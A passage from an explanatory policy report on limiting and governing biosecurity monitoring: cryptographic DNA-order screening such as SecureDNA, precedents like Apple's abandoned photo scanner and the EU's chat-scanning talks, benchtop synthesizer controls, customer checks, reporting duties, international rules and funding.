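| DNA orders | A match with a listed sequence | The provider, and some screening services | Keyed hashes and query limits, in SecureDNA | Sealed records with split keys |
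| Laboratories | A departure from the usual pattern, or a gap in the records | The laboratory and its inspectors | Access controls | Ledgers that hold hashes |
| Sewage | A listed pathogen, or signs of genetic engineering | The sequencing laboratory, and the public once it releases the data | Filters for human DNA, and withheld place names | Differential privacy for small sites |
| Chatbots | A classifier's judgement under the company's own rules | The company's computers, and its staff after a flag | Automated triage and grouped summaries | Differential privacy for grouped summaries |

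DNA screening doesn't have a perfect definition either, as the disagreements in NIST's comparison showed. But the tools' developers could trace each disagreement to a particular sequence and argue about whether it belonged on the list. Two reviewers who disagree about whether a conversation is suspicious have no comparable list entry to examine.

Of the three, sewage monitoring is most like DNA screening, because a programme can list the pathogens it wants to find. An oblivious system could compare sewage sequences with a secret list, but SecureDNA's current capacity of 4 trillion bases a year would cover only about 13 average CASPER samples, which contain about 300 billion bases each. A list also can't include unknown pathogens, and finding those is the main reason to sequence everything.

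Without an exact definition of what to flag, a cryptographic limit is weaker in three ways. First, the system needs a model that interprets whole records, and running one on hidden data is slow or depends on secure enclaves. Second, nobody can measure the false-alarm rate properly, because experts may not agree on which flags were mistakes. Third, a person has to read any record the model can't classify confidently, so encryption keeps only the other records private.

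Monitoring could be limited more strictly if it answered only narrow questions. A laboratory could prove that all its vials are accounted for, or a sewage programme could report only whether it had found smallpox. Either answer would reveal very little about innocent people, but a monitor restricted to such questions would miss any threat its designers had not thought to ask about.

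## What stops a limited system from being widened?

Whoever controls the hazard list can change what a monitoring system looks for without breaking any of its cryptography. A private matching protocol can prove that the system reveals only matches, but not that the list contains only biological hazards.

The operators could also loosen the rule for what counts as a match, send flags to more agencies, or ask providers for more data with each query. These are questions of flow governance. Trask and colleagues take most of their examples of it from law and physical security, such as executors of wills and deposit boxes that need several keys.

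### Apple's photo scanner

The closest precedent is a system that Apple announced in August 2021 to find child sexual abuse images among photos on their way to iCloud, its online storage service. Other companies already scanned photos on their own servers, where they could read them. In a security review published that month, Apple (2021) described a search that began on the customer's own device:

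1. The device calculates a perceptual hash of each photo. Unlike an ordinary hash, this code is meant to stay the same when someone crops or resizes the picture.
2. The device compares the code with an encrypted list in its operating system, without learning whether it matches.
3. The device uploads the photo with a "safety voucher" that contains the encrypted result.
4. Apple's servers can open the vouchers for matching photos only after the account passes a threshold, initially set at 30 matches. The other vouchers stay sealed.
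5. Apple's reviewers look at a reduced copy of each matching photo. If they confirm the match, Apple disables the account and reports it to a child safety organisation, which works with the police.

Devices also sent some dummy vouchers, so that Apple couldn't count the matches in accounts below the threshold.

The threshold was mainly meant to prevent false alarms. Apple compared 100 million harmless photos with the list and found three false matches. It then assumed a much worse rate, one in a million, and chose a threshold of 30 matches to keep the chance of wrongly flagging any given account below one in a trillion. At the assumed rate, an account with a million photos would have one false match on average and would almost never reach 30. This holds only if the errors are independent, which they might not be for a burst of near-identical photos.

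Biological monitoring can't easily use this defence. Apple was looking for people who kept collections of illegal images, but a single DNA order could matter, so a screening system has to act on the first match.

### The critics and Apple's reply

Critics worried that a government would have other images added to the list, such as political cartoons. Apple accepted that wrong images could get in, by mistake or through coercion. It planned to include an image only if at least two child safety organisations, under different governments, had submitted it independently. Every user would get the same list, so nobody could give one suspect a special version. Apple would also publish a root hash, a short code calculated from the whole encrypted list, which users could compare with the one on their device. An outside auditor could check that the list contained only entries the organisations had in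 common. Separately, Apple promised to refuse any government demand to add other images.

These were serious protections against a secret change by Apple or one government, but they were weaker against two governments working together, since each could pressure its own organisation. The auditor would see no images, so it could establish where an entry came from but not what it showed. Only Apple's reviewers would see that, and only after an account had passed the threshold.

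The law also limits a company's ability to keep a promise to refuse. *Security Is Not Enough* (Monteiro, 2026), a study of encryption policy, reports that when Apple later offered end-to-end encryption for iCloud, the British government issued an order against it. Apple switched the feature off in the UK and challenged the order. The government tried unsuccessfully to keep the case secret.

The matching itself had flaws. Within 48 hours of the hashing code's publication, researchers had created images that falsely matched and altered others so that they no longer matched. Apple replied that a second, undisclosed classifier would check matches before a person saw them.

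But the main objection in *Bugs in Our Pockets*, a 2021 report by fourteen security researchers, would apply even without such flaws. The report objected to "the bulk scanning of everyone's private data" without a warrant or suspicion, and warned that Apple's tool would make surveillance cheap. Monteiro points out that the report didn't claim the tool was less secure than scanning on a company's servers.

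Two cryptographers whose work SecureDNA uses took opposite sides. Ronald Rivest, who helped design its protocol, co-wrote the critical report. Benny Pinkas, who co-invented the keyed scrambling it uses, wrote one of three favourable assessments that Apple published. Rivest could consistently support screening DNA orders and oppose searching phones if it matters where a search takes place. A DNA provider has to read an order to make it, whereas people expect their phone to serve only them.

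Apple postponed the system in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022, although nobody had broken the cryptography that hid innocent photos. In an August 2023 letter to a child safety group, which Wired published, an Apple executive gave reasons much like the critics'. The executive wrote that scanning for one type of content would make bulk surveillance possible, would give data thieves new weaknesses to exploit, and could create a desire to search other encrypted messages.

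### The EU's message-scanning rules

The European Union has been debating a similar search of private messages since 2022. The European Commission's original proposal covered end-to-end encrypted messages, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), a community news site's summary of the talks. Software on the user's device can scan such messages before they are encrypted.

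Temporary EU rules let messaging companies search voluntarily for child sexual abuse material. The rules lapsed in April 2026 after the European Parliament voted against extending them. *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (Bertuzzi and Genovese, 2026) reports that Parliament revived them in July, with a last-minute exemption for end-to-end encrypted services. The Council of the EU (2026), which represents the member governments, then approved the text, with Hungary voting against and Belgium abstaining. France voted in favour but objected to the exemption's "very broad" wording and insisted that the permanent rules were a separate matter.

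The talks on permanent rules are about whom companies may scan and what they may look for. At least nine governments want companies to be free to search for known images, new images and attempts to groom children. Parliament wants to allow only searches that are approved in advance, target specific users and look for known images. The sixth round of talks ended without agreement on scanning private chats (Rudl 2026, *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*).

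By late November, the negotiators had provisionally excluded encrypted messages. But *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reports a warning from the German Bar Association that Ireland, which chairs the Council, now proposes to drop the explicit protection for these messages. The association says this could allow scanning on users' devices. Nearly 600 scientists have signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning, according to the campaigner Breyer (2026) in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*. As of 2 December, the negotiators had not reached an agreement, and the talks were due to finish on 8 December. If the talks fail, the temporary rules continue until April 2028.

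Extending detection from known images to new images and grooming would require a different method, because software can match known images against a list but needs a classifier to assess unfamiliar images or conversations.

The dispute also shows that a legal limit can be insecure, since the protection for encrypted messages was in doubt again less than five months after Parliament won it. But political pressure has limited scanning too. Parliament let the temporary rules lapse for three months, and the main proposal no longer contains the language that would have made scanning on devices compulsory.

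### Lawful-surveillance protocols

Monteiro surveys research on what he calls lawful-surveillance protocols, which let investigators access private data only under conditions that cryptography helps enforce.

A series of bank robberies inspired one protocol for limiting what investigators see. In 2010, the FBI was looking for a group that had robbed banks in three cities in Arizona and Colorado. A witness had seen members of the group using a mobile phone, so agents obtained lists of the phones that had connected to towers near each bank and looked for numbers that appeared on all three. This led them to a suspect, but it also gave the FBI data on 149,999 people. Under the protocol, which researchers proposed later, the phone company's records would stay encrypted and the FBI would receive only the numbers that appeared on every list.

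The proposal is much like private DNA screening and has the same weakness. It hides the FBI's query from the phone company, so the company couldn't tell whether agents were asking about three robberies or three political demonstrations.

Wright and Varia's "crumple zones" would limit surveillance by making it expensive. An agency could break encrypted messages, but only after an initial investment of hundreds of millions to billions of dollars, and each break would then cost $1,000 to $1 million. At $1,000 each, opening one message from each of 10 million people would cost $10 billion. The expense would discourage mass surveillance but wouldn't restrict an agency to lawful targets, because the design doesn't require a judge's approval or public notice.

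Under ARLEAS, a system designed by Green and colleagues, the police can decrypt a message only after a judge authorizes it and information about the interception appears in a public ledger. A corrupt judge and police officer could still abuse the system together, but they would leave a public record. A hazard list could work the same way, with no new entry taking effect until a record of its approval is public.

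Researchers on different sides of the debate agree that no such design is ready for billions of phones. A hazard list has far fewer users and changes less often, so a public record of its changes should be easier to build.

### More than security

Opponents of police access to encrypted data usually argue that any means of access built for the police would also let in criminals and foreign spies. Monteiro accepts this argument but considers it incomplete. If the risk of a break-in were the only objection, a secure enough protocol would remove that objection, even though it would still build a search tool into everybody's phone.

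Monteiro illustrates this with a hypothetical law that would require every phone to store its own unlocking key, which the police could use with the manufacturer's help after seizing the phone. The law would also ban the police from buying hacking tools. These tools rely on flaws that manufacturers haven't fixed, so a smaller market for them might lead to more repairs and safer phones overall. If privacy meant only security, the law would count as expanding privacy. He thinks it would be a mistake to judge the law only by its overall effect on security.

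He doesn't fully explain what is missing. He suggests that the central place of phones in private life matters, as does the fact that the search covers the whole population and runs constantly without suspicion. He shows that a secure search can still be objectionable, but he gives no way to weigh that objection against the risk of a pandemic.

These concerns are weaker for DNA orders than for phones, because an order is a purchase from a company that has to read it. They are stronger for benchtop synthesizers, where the check treats the machine's owner as a possible adversary. They are strongest for Drexler's proposed AI, which would search the records of people nobody suspects.

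### SecureDNA's unreadable list

Nobody is meant to know SecureDNA's full hazard list in readable form. This avoids advertising new threats, and it also means that no single employee can leak the whole list or be forced to hand it over.

But because the list is unreadable, nobody can check what is on it, and customers have to trust that no government is pressing its keepers to add something else. Splitting the key among several keyservers doesn't solve this, because their operators see only blinded numbers.

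Providers are a better safeguard because they can read their own orders. If the system reported a maize gene as a hazard, the provider would notice something was wrong, much as Apple's reviewers would have noticed a political cartoon. This works only if the system reports every match to the provider. A dishonest database operator could secretly record a match and tell the provider there was none. The main risk from a widened list is therefore secret spying on research, since wrongful refusals would attract complaints.

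One compromise would be to publish the names of the regulated pathogens and genes on the list and keep secret only the newly recognised threats and the exact matching criteria. Auditors could then concentrate on the entries the public can't see.

### Ways to check a secret list

Splitting a key between several holders can prevent one organisation from using it alone, but only if the holders are independent of each other. The Clipper Chip, a US government encryption scheme from the 1990s, split its keys between two agencies of the same government, and American companies expected foreign customers to reject it. SecureDNA's protection likewise depends on who runs its keyservers and which governments can give those operators orders.

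Apple's rule that two organisations must submit the same entry could work for DNA with SecureDNA's existing keyed hash. Several health or biosafety bodies would each obtain keyed hashes for their own hazards, and the database would accept only keyed hashes submitted by at least two of them. In the earlier example with small numbers, if two bodies each submitted the piece that hashes to 4, both would get 18, even if they used different blinding values. If only one body submitted a piece that hashes to 2, the database would receive a single 8 and discard it.

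A new threat may be known to only one group, which would have to tell a second body before the system could screen for it. This adds a possible leak, but for most entries the extra check seems worth the risk, since sharing a secret with one trusted body is much less risky than publishing it. The bodies would also have to use the same software to predict altered versions of a hazard, or their codes wouldn't match.

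The public would still have to trust that the rule was applied to the database. *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2023) addresses this problem for photo-scanning systems like Apple's. One of its protocols lets anyone verify that named outside groups approved the hidden list. Another proves that a particular lawful image is not on the list, and a third eventually notifies users of false matches.

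Applied to DNA, a proof of approval could show that bodies in several countries had accepted the current list. It couldn't show that they had examined the list carefully, or rule out that they had agreed to abuse it. A proof of absence could show that the list contained nothing from a chosen set of crop genomes. But if anyone could request such a proof for any sequence, people could gradually learn what was on the list, so the operator would have to agree in advance on which harmless genomes to check.

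A public log could record a new root hash after every change to the list, along with the number of entries added and the bodies that approved them. The dates in the log might reveal that someone had just discovered a threat. Updating the list on a fixed schedule, with some dummy entries, would hide this, but urgent additions would have to wait or break the pattern. If each provider's receipt included the current root hash, providers could compare receipts to check whether the database reported using the same list for all of them.

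Query limits protect the list from extraction but don't stop the people who maintain it from adding entries. They can also hinder an audit. An auditor might want to run the whole maize genome, about 2.3 billion bases, through the system to check that nothing matches. At SecureDNA's stated capacity of 4 trillion bases a year, one pass would occupy the whole system for about five hours, far more than an ordinary account should be allowed. The test would also miss any entries whose matches were hidden.

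Auditors could instead inspect a random sample of readable entries under a confidentiality agreement. If 1% of the entries were improper, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. But if someone had added only ten improper entries to a list of a million, the same sample would have about a 0.3% chance. Sampling can detect a broad change of purpose but would probably miss a few targeted additions. Auditors would have to review every new entry to find those.

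| Remedy | What it helps prevent | What it can't prevent | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Several keyholders | One organisation using the key alone | Improper entries that the keyholders can't read | In use at SecureDNA |
| Public proof of approval | A list that the named bodies never approved | Bad decisions or collusion by those bodies | Researched for photo scanning, with no known use in DNA screening |
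| Log of list changes | Secret changes to the official list | Matching against a second, hidden list | Planned by Apple but never launched, with no known public version at SecureDNA |
| Query limits | Extraction of the list by users | Improper entries by the list's keepers | In use at SecureDNA |
| Outside audit | Faults and abuses that the auditors can see | Changes made after the audit | One detailed published review of SecureDNA, which didn't cover the biology behind the list |

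The protections SecureDNA already uses mostly keep outsiders from learning what is on its list. The measures that would help outsiders check the list's purpose are still mostly proposals.

### Would limited monitoring prevent something harsher?

The best argument for building a limited system now is that governments may build a worse one after an attack. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act, which expanded surveillance powers, within seven weeks of the 11 September 2001 attacks. After an engineered pandemic, officials would probably act as quickly and demand any existing data, including providers' readable archives. A tested private system could give them useful answers sooner and give civil liberties groups a practical alternative to propose. It might also prevent the attack. The pioneers of lawful-surveillance protocols reasoned similarly; according to Monteiro, they regarded surveillance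 as inevitable and wanted cryptography to control it.

Opponents can reply that the same emergency would also put pressure on the limited system. Its connections to providers would already exist, so officials could widen the search by updating a list instead of spending years building a new system. People who expect this may also change their behaviour long before it happens, for example by avoiding legitimate but sensitive research.

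In *Opacity as Constitutional Capacity*, Alston and Carugati give another reason to expect gradual widening. Legislatures and courts make mistakes in both directions, but mistakes that let the state see more tend to last, while those that favour privacy are easily reversed. Suppose five decisions widen a system too far and five narrow it too much. If later decisions reverse one of the widenings and four of the narrowings, the system ends up wider even though the original mistakes were balanced. The EU's temporary rules fit this pattern in that the lapse in scanning lasted only three months, but the exemption for encrypted messages is a change towards narrower scanning.

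Both arguments depend on how hard the limits would be to remove in the weeks after an attack. An agency could drop an internal policy in a day. Persuading three keyholders in different countries would take longer, though a frightened public might support removing the limits.

Limits on what data a system receives are probably the hardest to remove quickly. SecureDNA's servers don't receive customers' names or readable orders. Its operators would have to change the software at every provider to start collecting them, and someone would probably notice. Widening the hazard list could do real harm to scientists and companies, but the system could still search only for DNA. A chatbot monitor already receives whatever people write, so its operator could switch it from looking for weapons to looking for politics by changing its instructions.

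## Which gaps are left to law and institutions?

Even a private and accurate screening system does nothing about a provider that never installs it. It also can't make anyone investigate a flagged order, and it can't settle a disagreement between two governments about what is dangerous. Law can do these things, but so far none of the United States, the EU, the UK, New Zealand or China requires every DNA synthesis provider in its market to screen orders.

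### Providers that don't screen

A provider that screens pays for protection that mostly benefits other people. IFP sees this as a basic reason voluntary screening has stalled, since responsible companies bear a cost that their competitors avoid. Cryptography can keep screening private, and a signed receipt can prove that it took place, but a law is needed to penalize providers that have no receipt.

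The US government has mainly tried to influence providers through research funding. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the idea to December 2006, when a federal advisory board recommended tying research money to the use of compliant providers. The government instead issued voluntary guidance in 2010, which was easier to update than a law and didn't need a regulator.

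Under a framework introduced in 2024, recipients of federal life sciences funding could buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesizers only from suppliers that followed it, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Suppliers had to screen orders, check the legitimacy of customers who wanted dangerous sequences or benchtop machines, report suspicious purchases and keep records for at least three years. They vouched for their own compliance. Two agencies were supposed to develop ways to test it, but hadn't done so when President Trump cancelled the underlying executive order in January 2025.

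The framework's first stage was due to start on 26 April 2025. Nine days later, Trump signed an executive order that gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework, but they took 18 months. In June 2026, Epstein and colleagues reported that researchers were confused about which rules still applied.

The replacement, which the White House issued on 5 November 2026, is stricter. According to NTI, suppliers to federally funded life scientists must send every order above a minimum length to a screener that NIST has verified, check who their customers are, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will maintain the list of sequences of concern and run mock attacks on screeners and suppliers. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole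 institution. The government can also use the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding it.

These penalties work only on people who want federal money. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that 25% of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding. The policy encourages suppliers to screen everyone's orders, but NTI found nothing in it to enforce this, so a company that sells only to private customers can ignore it.

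The policy could also weaken before it takes full effect in October 2027. A future president can revise it, and NIST's duties depend on available funding. The Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy said that NIST has a great deal to do in a short time and may not get the money (quoted in 王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*).

Congress could close the funding gap. The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced in the Senate in January, would direct the Commerce Department to write binding rules within a year of enactment. According to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, the bill would cover every provider that sells to US customers and require audits and adversarial testing. PolicyRisk's summary, *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation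 Act of 2026*, puts the maximum civil penalty at $500,000 for an individual and $750,000 for an organisation.

A related House bill, H.R. 10197, was still in committee after its introduction on 31 August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)*. The House passed a third, less demanding bill in July and sent it to the Senate. This bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2026), would support the development of screening standards, which the House Science Committee's *H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* describes as voluntary and "without regulation". All three bills lapse if they don't become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. NTI wants the next Congress to pass a single bill combining the two stricter ones.

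None of these US measures puts much emphasis on customer privacy. Under the 2024 framework, suppliers were to protect their data from cyberattack. NTI's account of the new policy mentions eight years of record-keeping but no limit on who may read a harmless order. The Cotton-Klobuchar bill goes furthest. According to PolicyRisk, it would require providers to support a privacy-preserving way to link related orders across companies. SecureDNA's log of matches and the sealed records that Baker and Church proposed are early attempts at this, but neither is ready to meet that requirement.

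### Benchtop synthesizers

The person being screened on a benchtop synthesizer also controls the machine that enforces the screening. The new US policy requires the machine to refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorized. But in 王's account, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy covers only new machines. It encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old ones but doesn't require them to.

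The number of older machines matters less while they can make only short pieces of DNA. When IFP published *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* in 2024, the most capable machine on sale made pieces of up to 120 bases, so it could not replace a provider of gene-length DNA. IFP worked with the forecasting platform Metaculus to predict how soon this would change.

| Forecast from December 2024 | Combined estimate | 25th to 75th percentile |
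| --- | --- | --- |
| First machine that can make 5,000 base pairs | September 2028 | August 2027 to May 2030 |
| First machine that can make 10,000 base pairs | July 2030 | July 2028 to January 2033 |
| Price of the cheapest 5,000-base-pair machine in 2030 | $190,000 | $112,000 to $298,000 |
| Worldwide sales of machines that can make 1,000 base pairs | 92 | 17 to 297 |
| Worldwide sales of machines that can make 5,000 base pairs | 54 | 11 to 172 |

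The sales forecasts are low. At typical prices of $70 to $210 per gene, $190,000 would buy roughly 900 to 2,700 genes from a provider, and a benchtop owner also has to pay for chemicals. Existing providers can adopt the same advances in synthesis, and some already sell at or below cost. One forecaster doubted there was much demand, because most laboratories can easily buy shorter pieces and join them. If the forecasts are right, regulators will face dozens or hundreds of advanced machines rather than tens of thousands, and could realistically set rules before the machines spread. But the forecasts are two years old, and AI design tools may have increased demand since then.

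The main technical dispute is whether a machine needs an internet connection. Supporters of on-device screening argue that hackers could use a connection to steal valuable sequences. Some secure facilities also ban connections, so requiring one would prevent manufacturers from selling to them. IFP replies that a fully isolated machine can't receive updates to its hazard list or report orders it has refused.

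IFP's compromise is to keep the machine offline but do the screening online:

1. The user submits the order to a central screening server from another computer.
2. If the order passes, the server returns a digital certificate that permits that sequence.
3. The user carries the permission into the facility on a hardware token.
4. The machine checks the permission and makes the DNA.

SecureDNA has already built this for benchtop machines, according to IFP. A laboratory secretive enough to keep its machine offline may still object to revealing the time and approximate length of each order to the server. It would also have to accept a short delay and a trip with the token for every order.

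The signature on the certificate can prove that the permission is genuine, but the manufacturer has to build a machine that requires a certificate. IFP therefore proposes banning the sale of benchtop synthesizers that lack independent security certification, much as most medical devices need clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration. It suggests that a private body could run the scheme with help from a computer security firm, to keep certification quick and cheap.

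Someone also has to know where each DNA synthesizer is. During consultations on the 2023 US guidance, commenters told the health department that manufacturers would have to track the machines throughout their working lives. IFP proposes also recording every transfer of the chemicals the machines use, as the United States does for prescription drugs. Tracking would make it harder to lose track of who owns a machine, but it would also create a new record of which laboratories make DNA and how much. Cryptography could hide parts of that record from most people, but a regulator would still need to decide who could see it and for how long.

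### Judging the customer

Cryptography can prove that a trusted body vouched for a customer, as SecureDNA's exemption tokens do, but a person at that body must first judge whether to vouch for the customer. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* finds that recent American, British, industry and international rules take broadly the same approach to this judgement. Under these rules, providers should verify every customer's identity and, if an order contains a dangerous sequence, also check that the customer is legitimate and has a legitimate use for the sequence.

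They agree less on what evidence is good enough. In 2024, Esvelt and two colleagues reported that 36 of 38 companies were willing to supply DNA that the researchers thought screening should have stopped. The industry consortium called the study misleading, saying that the companies knew the orders came from people affiliated with well-known MIT laboratories and that its members had screened both the sequences and the customers correctly. An affiliation with a respected laboratory is good evidence that a customer is a real scientist, but it shows little about what that person plans to do.

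The 2010 US guidance let customers without such an affiliation offer references to show who they were and why they needed the DNA. But officials rejected a proposal to let customers appeal a refusal, because companies already reserved the right to turn down orders for many reasons.

That was a reasonable answer when a rejected customer could try another company. It is much weaker if the law makes every company apply the same test, or if companies share a single credential. Sentinel Bio is supporting work on such a credential that would also cover AI platforms, so someone wrongly refused it could lose access to both DNA and AI tools. A law that requires universal customer screening should therefore give rejected customers a right to appeal and a right to an explanation, except for details that would help someone misuse the system.

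The UK guidance asks providers to have customers update their information every 18 months. This is sensible because people change jobs, but it means providers must keep personal files even on customers whose orders have never matched anything. A zero-knowledge proof could let a customer show that a university's approval is still current without sending their whole file again. The university would still have to withdraw the approval when the customer left.

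### Flags that nobody has to investigate

A protocol can prove when a flag reached the right office, but it can't make anyone there read it. For most of the past two decades, US providers didn't have to send one. An early industry group, formed in 2006, worked out a reporting procedure with the FBI, but the group relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive. The 2010 guidance advised providers to contact their nearest FBI office if they couldn't resolve a concern. Epstein and colleagues note that companies still find reporting difficult because customers expect their intellectual property to be protected.

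According to NTI, the new US policy requires suppliers to report unresolved concerns and verified screeners to report flagged orders directly to federal authorities. NIST will set the procedures and deadlines. Reporting by screeners removes a conflict of interest, because a supplier may not want to report its own customer to the police.

It also creates a difficulty for cryptographic screening. Because SecureDNA doesn't receive customers' names, as a verified screener it could report only the provider's account, the time and the match, and investigators would have to ask the provider who placed the order. This would protect the customer better than an automatic report with a name. But if NIST required screeners to include names, SecureDNA would have to start collecting them, which it was deliberately designed not to do. The procedures could affect privacy more than any further improvement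 to the keyed hash.

The number of reports also matters. Baum and colleagues expected about 50 legitimate requests for controlled sequences a day worldwide, and Mehta and Hopkins put the US share of synthetic DNA purchases at 30 to 40%. If the US share of controlled-sequence requests is similar, that means 15 to 20 a day, or about 5,500 to 7,300 a year. Sending all of them to the FBI would put thousands of vaccine researchers and other scientists into police files. It would make more sense to exclude orders covered by a valid exemption and let providers resolve the easy cases first.

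NTI describes duties to report but no duty for the FBI to investigate those reports. Monrad and colleagues want to develop better channels for passing signs of misuse to the police, and expect these to become more important over time. Such a channel would need enough staff with biological training and a rule for deleting reports about people the police have cleared.

### Different countries, different rules

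A German provider might sell to an American customer and use a screening service in Switzerland. The service could use a keyed hash to compare the order with all three countries' hazard lists, but the hash couldn't determine which list should take precedence or which country's police should receive a flag.

Governments are at very different stages. The table combines NTI's account of the US policy with Mehta and Hopkins's October 2026 survey of other countries.

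| Jurisdiction | Main measure | Who has to screen | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | National policy of November 2026 | Suppliers to federally funded life scientists | In force in stages until October 2027 |
| European Union | Biotech Act, proposed in December 2025 | All businesses that sell or make synthetic DNA in the EU | Under consideration, with adoption expected in 2027 |
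| United Kingdom | Screening guidance of October 2024 | No one, because the guidance is voluntary | Published |
| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | Private companies, under rules that a regulator would write | Stalled |
| China | No national screening policy | No one | Some large companies screen voluntarily |

The EU proposal is the most demanding. Member states would audit providers according to risk and could fine them up to 5% of their annual global revenue. The proposal also covers benchtop synthesizers and requires checks on people who order dangerous sequences. Unlike the US policy, it would apply regardless of who funds the research.

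The UK guidance has no comparable enforcement, although IFP reports that the government made mandatory screening a priority in 2025. A British analysis cited by IFP estimates that every £1 spent on mandatory screening would bring £3.50 in benefits, for a net gain of £150 million a year over 20 years. Any such estimate depends heavily on the chance of an engineered pandemic, which nobody can measure well.

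New Zealand's bill has stalled in a dispute over its provisions on genetically modified organisms, which have little to do with screening. In China, BGI and Tsingke Biotech have joined the industry consortium without a national requirement. Mehta and Hopkins warn that mistrust between the United States and China can stop the two countries from sharing information about suspicious customers.

Data protection law gives customers some privacy. IFP notes that the UK guidance refers to the UK's version of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the EU, New Zealand and China have their own general laws on personal information. These laws protect a customer's name and address, but generally not a company's secret drug sequence, whose protection depends on trade secret law and contracts. No government in the table is known to require that screening services check orders without reading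 them.

Countries differ in what their laws list as controlled, as well as in the duties they impose. Berman gives the example of Singapore, whose export law covers synthetic DNA from controlled pathogens while its domestic law lists only the natural organisms. France has added synthetic DNA to its domestic controls but hasn't told providers how to screen for it. An international standard can help companies agree on a method, but RAND points out that countries don't have to adopt the ISO standards.

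Governments can also write poor definitions. A 2004 US law punishes unauthorized synthesis of the smallpox virus with 25 years to life in prison. The law defines the virus so broadly that it arguably covers the harmless relative used in the smallpox vaccine, and the government's own advisory board recommended repealing the law. In 2024, US officials narrowed another definition before it took effect. Their draft framework covered any sequence found only in a regulated organism, but the final version covered only genes known to contribute to disease or toxicity. A careful legal definition like this can also protect privacy, because providers have fewer harmless orders to investigate.

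Trade can spread one country's rules without a treaty. IFP spoke to a German provider that had adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to remain eligible for US grants. Mehta and Hopkins think US rules for the whole domestic market could affect about half the world's orders. But this influence reaches only companies that want American customers, and a foreign provider could screen its American orders and leave the rest unchecked.

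### Should the public know who screens?

Sentinel Bio has four targets for 2030:

- More than 80% of companies that provide synthetic DNA or benchtop machines screen both orders and customers.
- Policies and public disclosures leave enough uncertainty that an attacker can't easily tell which providers might let an order through.
- Genetic material stays cheap and easy for legitimate customers to get.
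- In realistic tests, 90% of providers correctly identify dangerous sequences.

If 80% of companies screened orders and 90% of those screened correctly, 72% of all companies would recognise a dangerous order. The second target, which Sentinel calls strategic ambiguity, is meant to keep attackers from finding the other 28%.

The new US policy conflicts with it. The health department will keep a public list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Funded researchers need the list to know where they may buy DNA. A public list also rewards companies that screen well and lets outsiders challenge a listing they think is wrong. But it gives some information about the suppliers that aren't on it. Monrad and colleagues nevertheless welcomed the policy as a big step towards their targets.

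A cryptographic lookup could let a researcher check one supplier without seeing the whole list. It would do little to keep the list secret, because anyone allowed to use the lookup could check all 200 or so gene-length providers one by one.

A law that covered every provider would reduce the conflict much more. Once all companies in a country have to screen, a list of them no longer shows which ones don't. Regulators could publish each company's legal status and the overall results of tests, but keep individual failures confidential while the company fixed them. If a company missed the deadline for fixing them, the regulator could stop it from selling DNA, which would protect the public better than announcing that its screening was poor.

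Secrecy about test results also makes claims about screening harder to check. IFP's argument that current screening is inadequate rests partly on three unpublished studies, and its writers collaborated on one of them. There is good reason to withhold the details, but readers then have to trust people who campaign for mandatory screening. An independent auditor could publish the share of providers that passed without identifying any of them, and other experts could examine the methods in confidence.

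In describing Sentinel's strategy, Monrad and colleagues also write that technical advances could make screening less robust than they had hoped, and that they would then give it a lower priority.

### Who pays, and who is in charge?

Free screening software still needs people to update its hazard list, run its servers and answer providers' questions. Philanthropy pays for much of this work. The Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, a voluntary group working on a shared definition of dangerous sequences, started with philanthropic money and now gets part of its income from members. It has classified more than 1.1 million sequences. IFP counts fewer than 50 people worldwide working full-time on securing DNA synthesis.

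In such a small field, one funder can have a lot of influence. Sentinel sets targets, pays for new tools, supports the credential project and advises policymakers. In November 2026, it hired Tessa Alexanian, who helped build the Common Mechanism, to run its DNA security programme. None of this is improper, and without philanthropic money some of the tools might not exist. But public authorities shouldn't depend on one donor's continued interest for a service that the law requires companies to use.

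Mehta and Hopkins warn that large companies can cope with regulation more easily than small ones and may benefit from rules that keep competitors out. If the same companies also funded the body that defines dangerous sequences, they might favour definitions that suit their existing software.

A small charge on each order could provide steadier funding. IFP compares the cost of customer checks with the $5.60 security fee that US airline passengers pay for each one-way trip, about 2% of an average domestic fare. The same share of a typical gene order would be $1.40 to $4.20, more than the estimated $1.18 cost of an AI-assisted customer check. A public body could collect the charge and distribute it to several screening services, so that providers could choose among them. Very cheap orders might need a lower rate.

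Control of the SecureDNA Foundation matters even more than its funding, because the foundation was still the system's only root of trust when Sherman and colleagues reviewed it. A thief who stole its root key might be able to forge convincing certificates. A court or government with power over the foundation might order it to withdraw someone's access. If the foundation ran out of money, the system would need a new operator. The consequences would be worse if benchtop machines couldn't run without SecureDNA's permission, because a failure at one Swiss nonprofit could stop work at laboratories in many countries.

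The foundation could split the root key among several organisations, as SecureDNA already does with its screening key. But people would still have to choose organisations with different donors and governments, replace any that closed, and decide what to do if the organisations disagreed.

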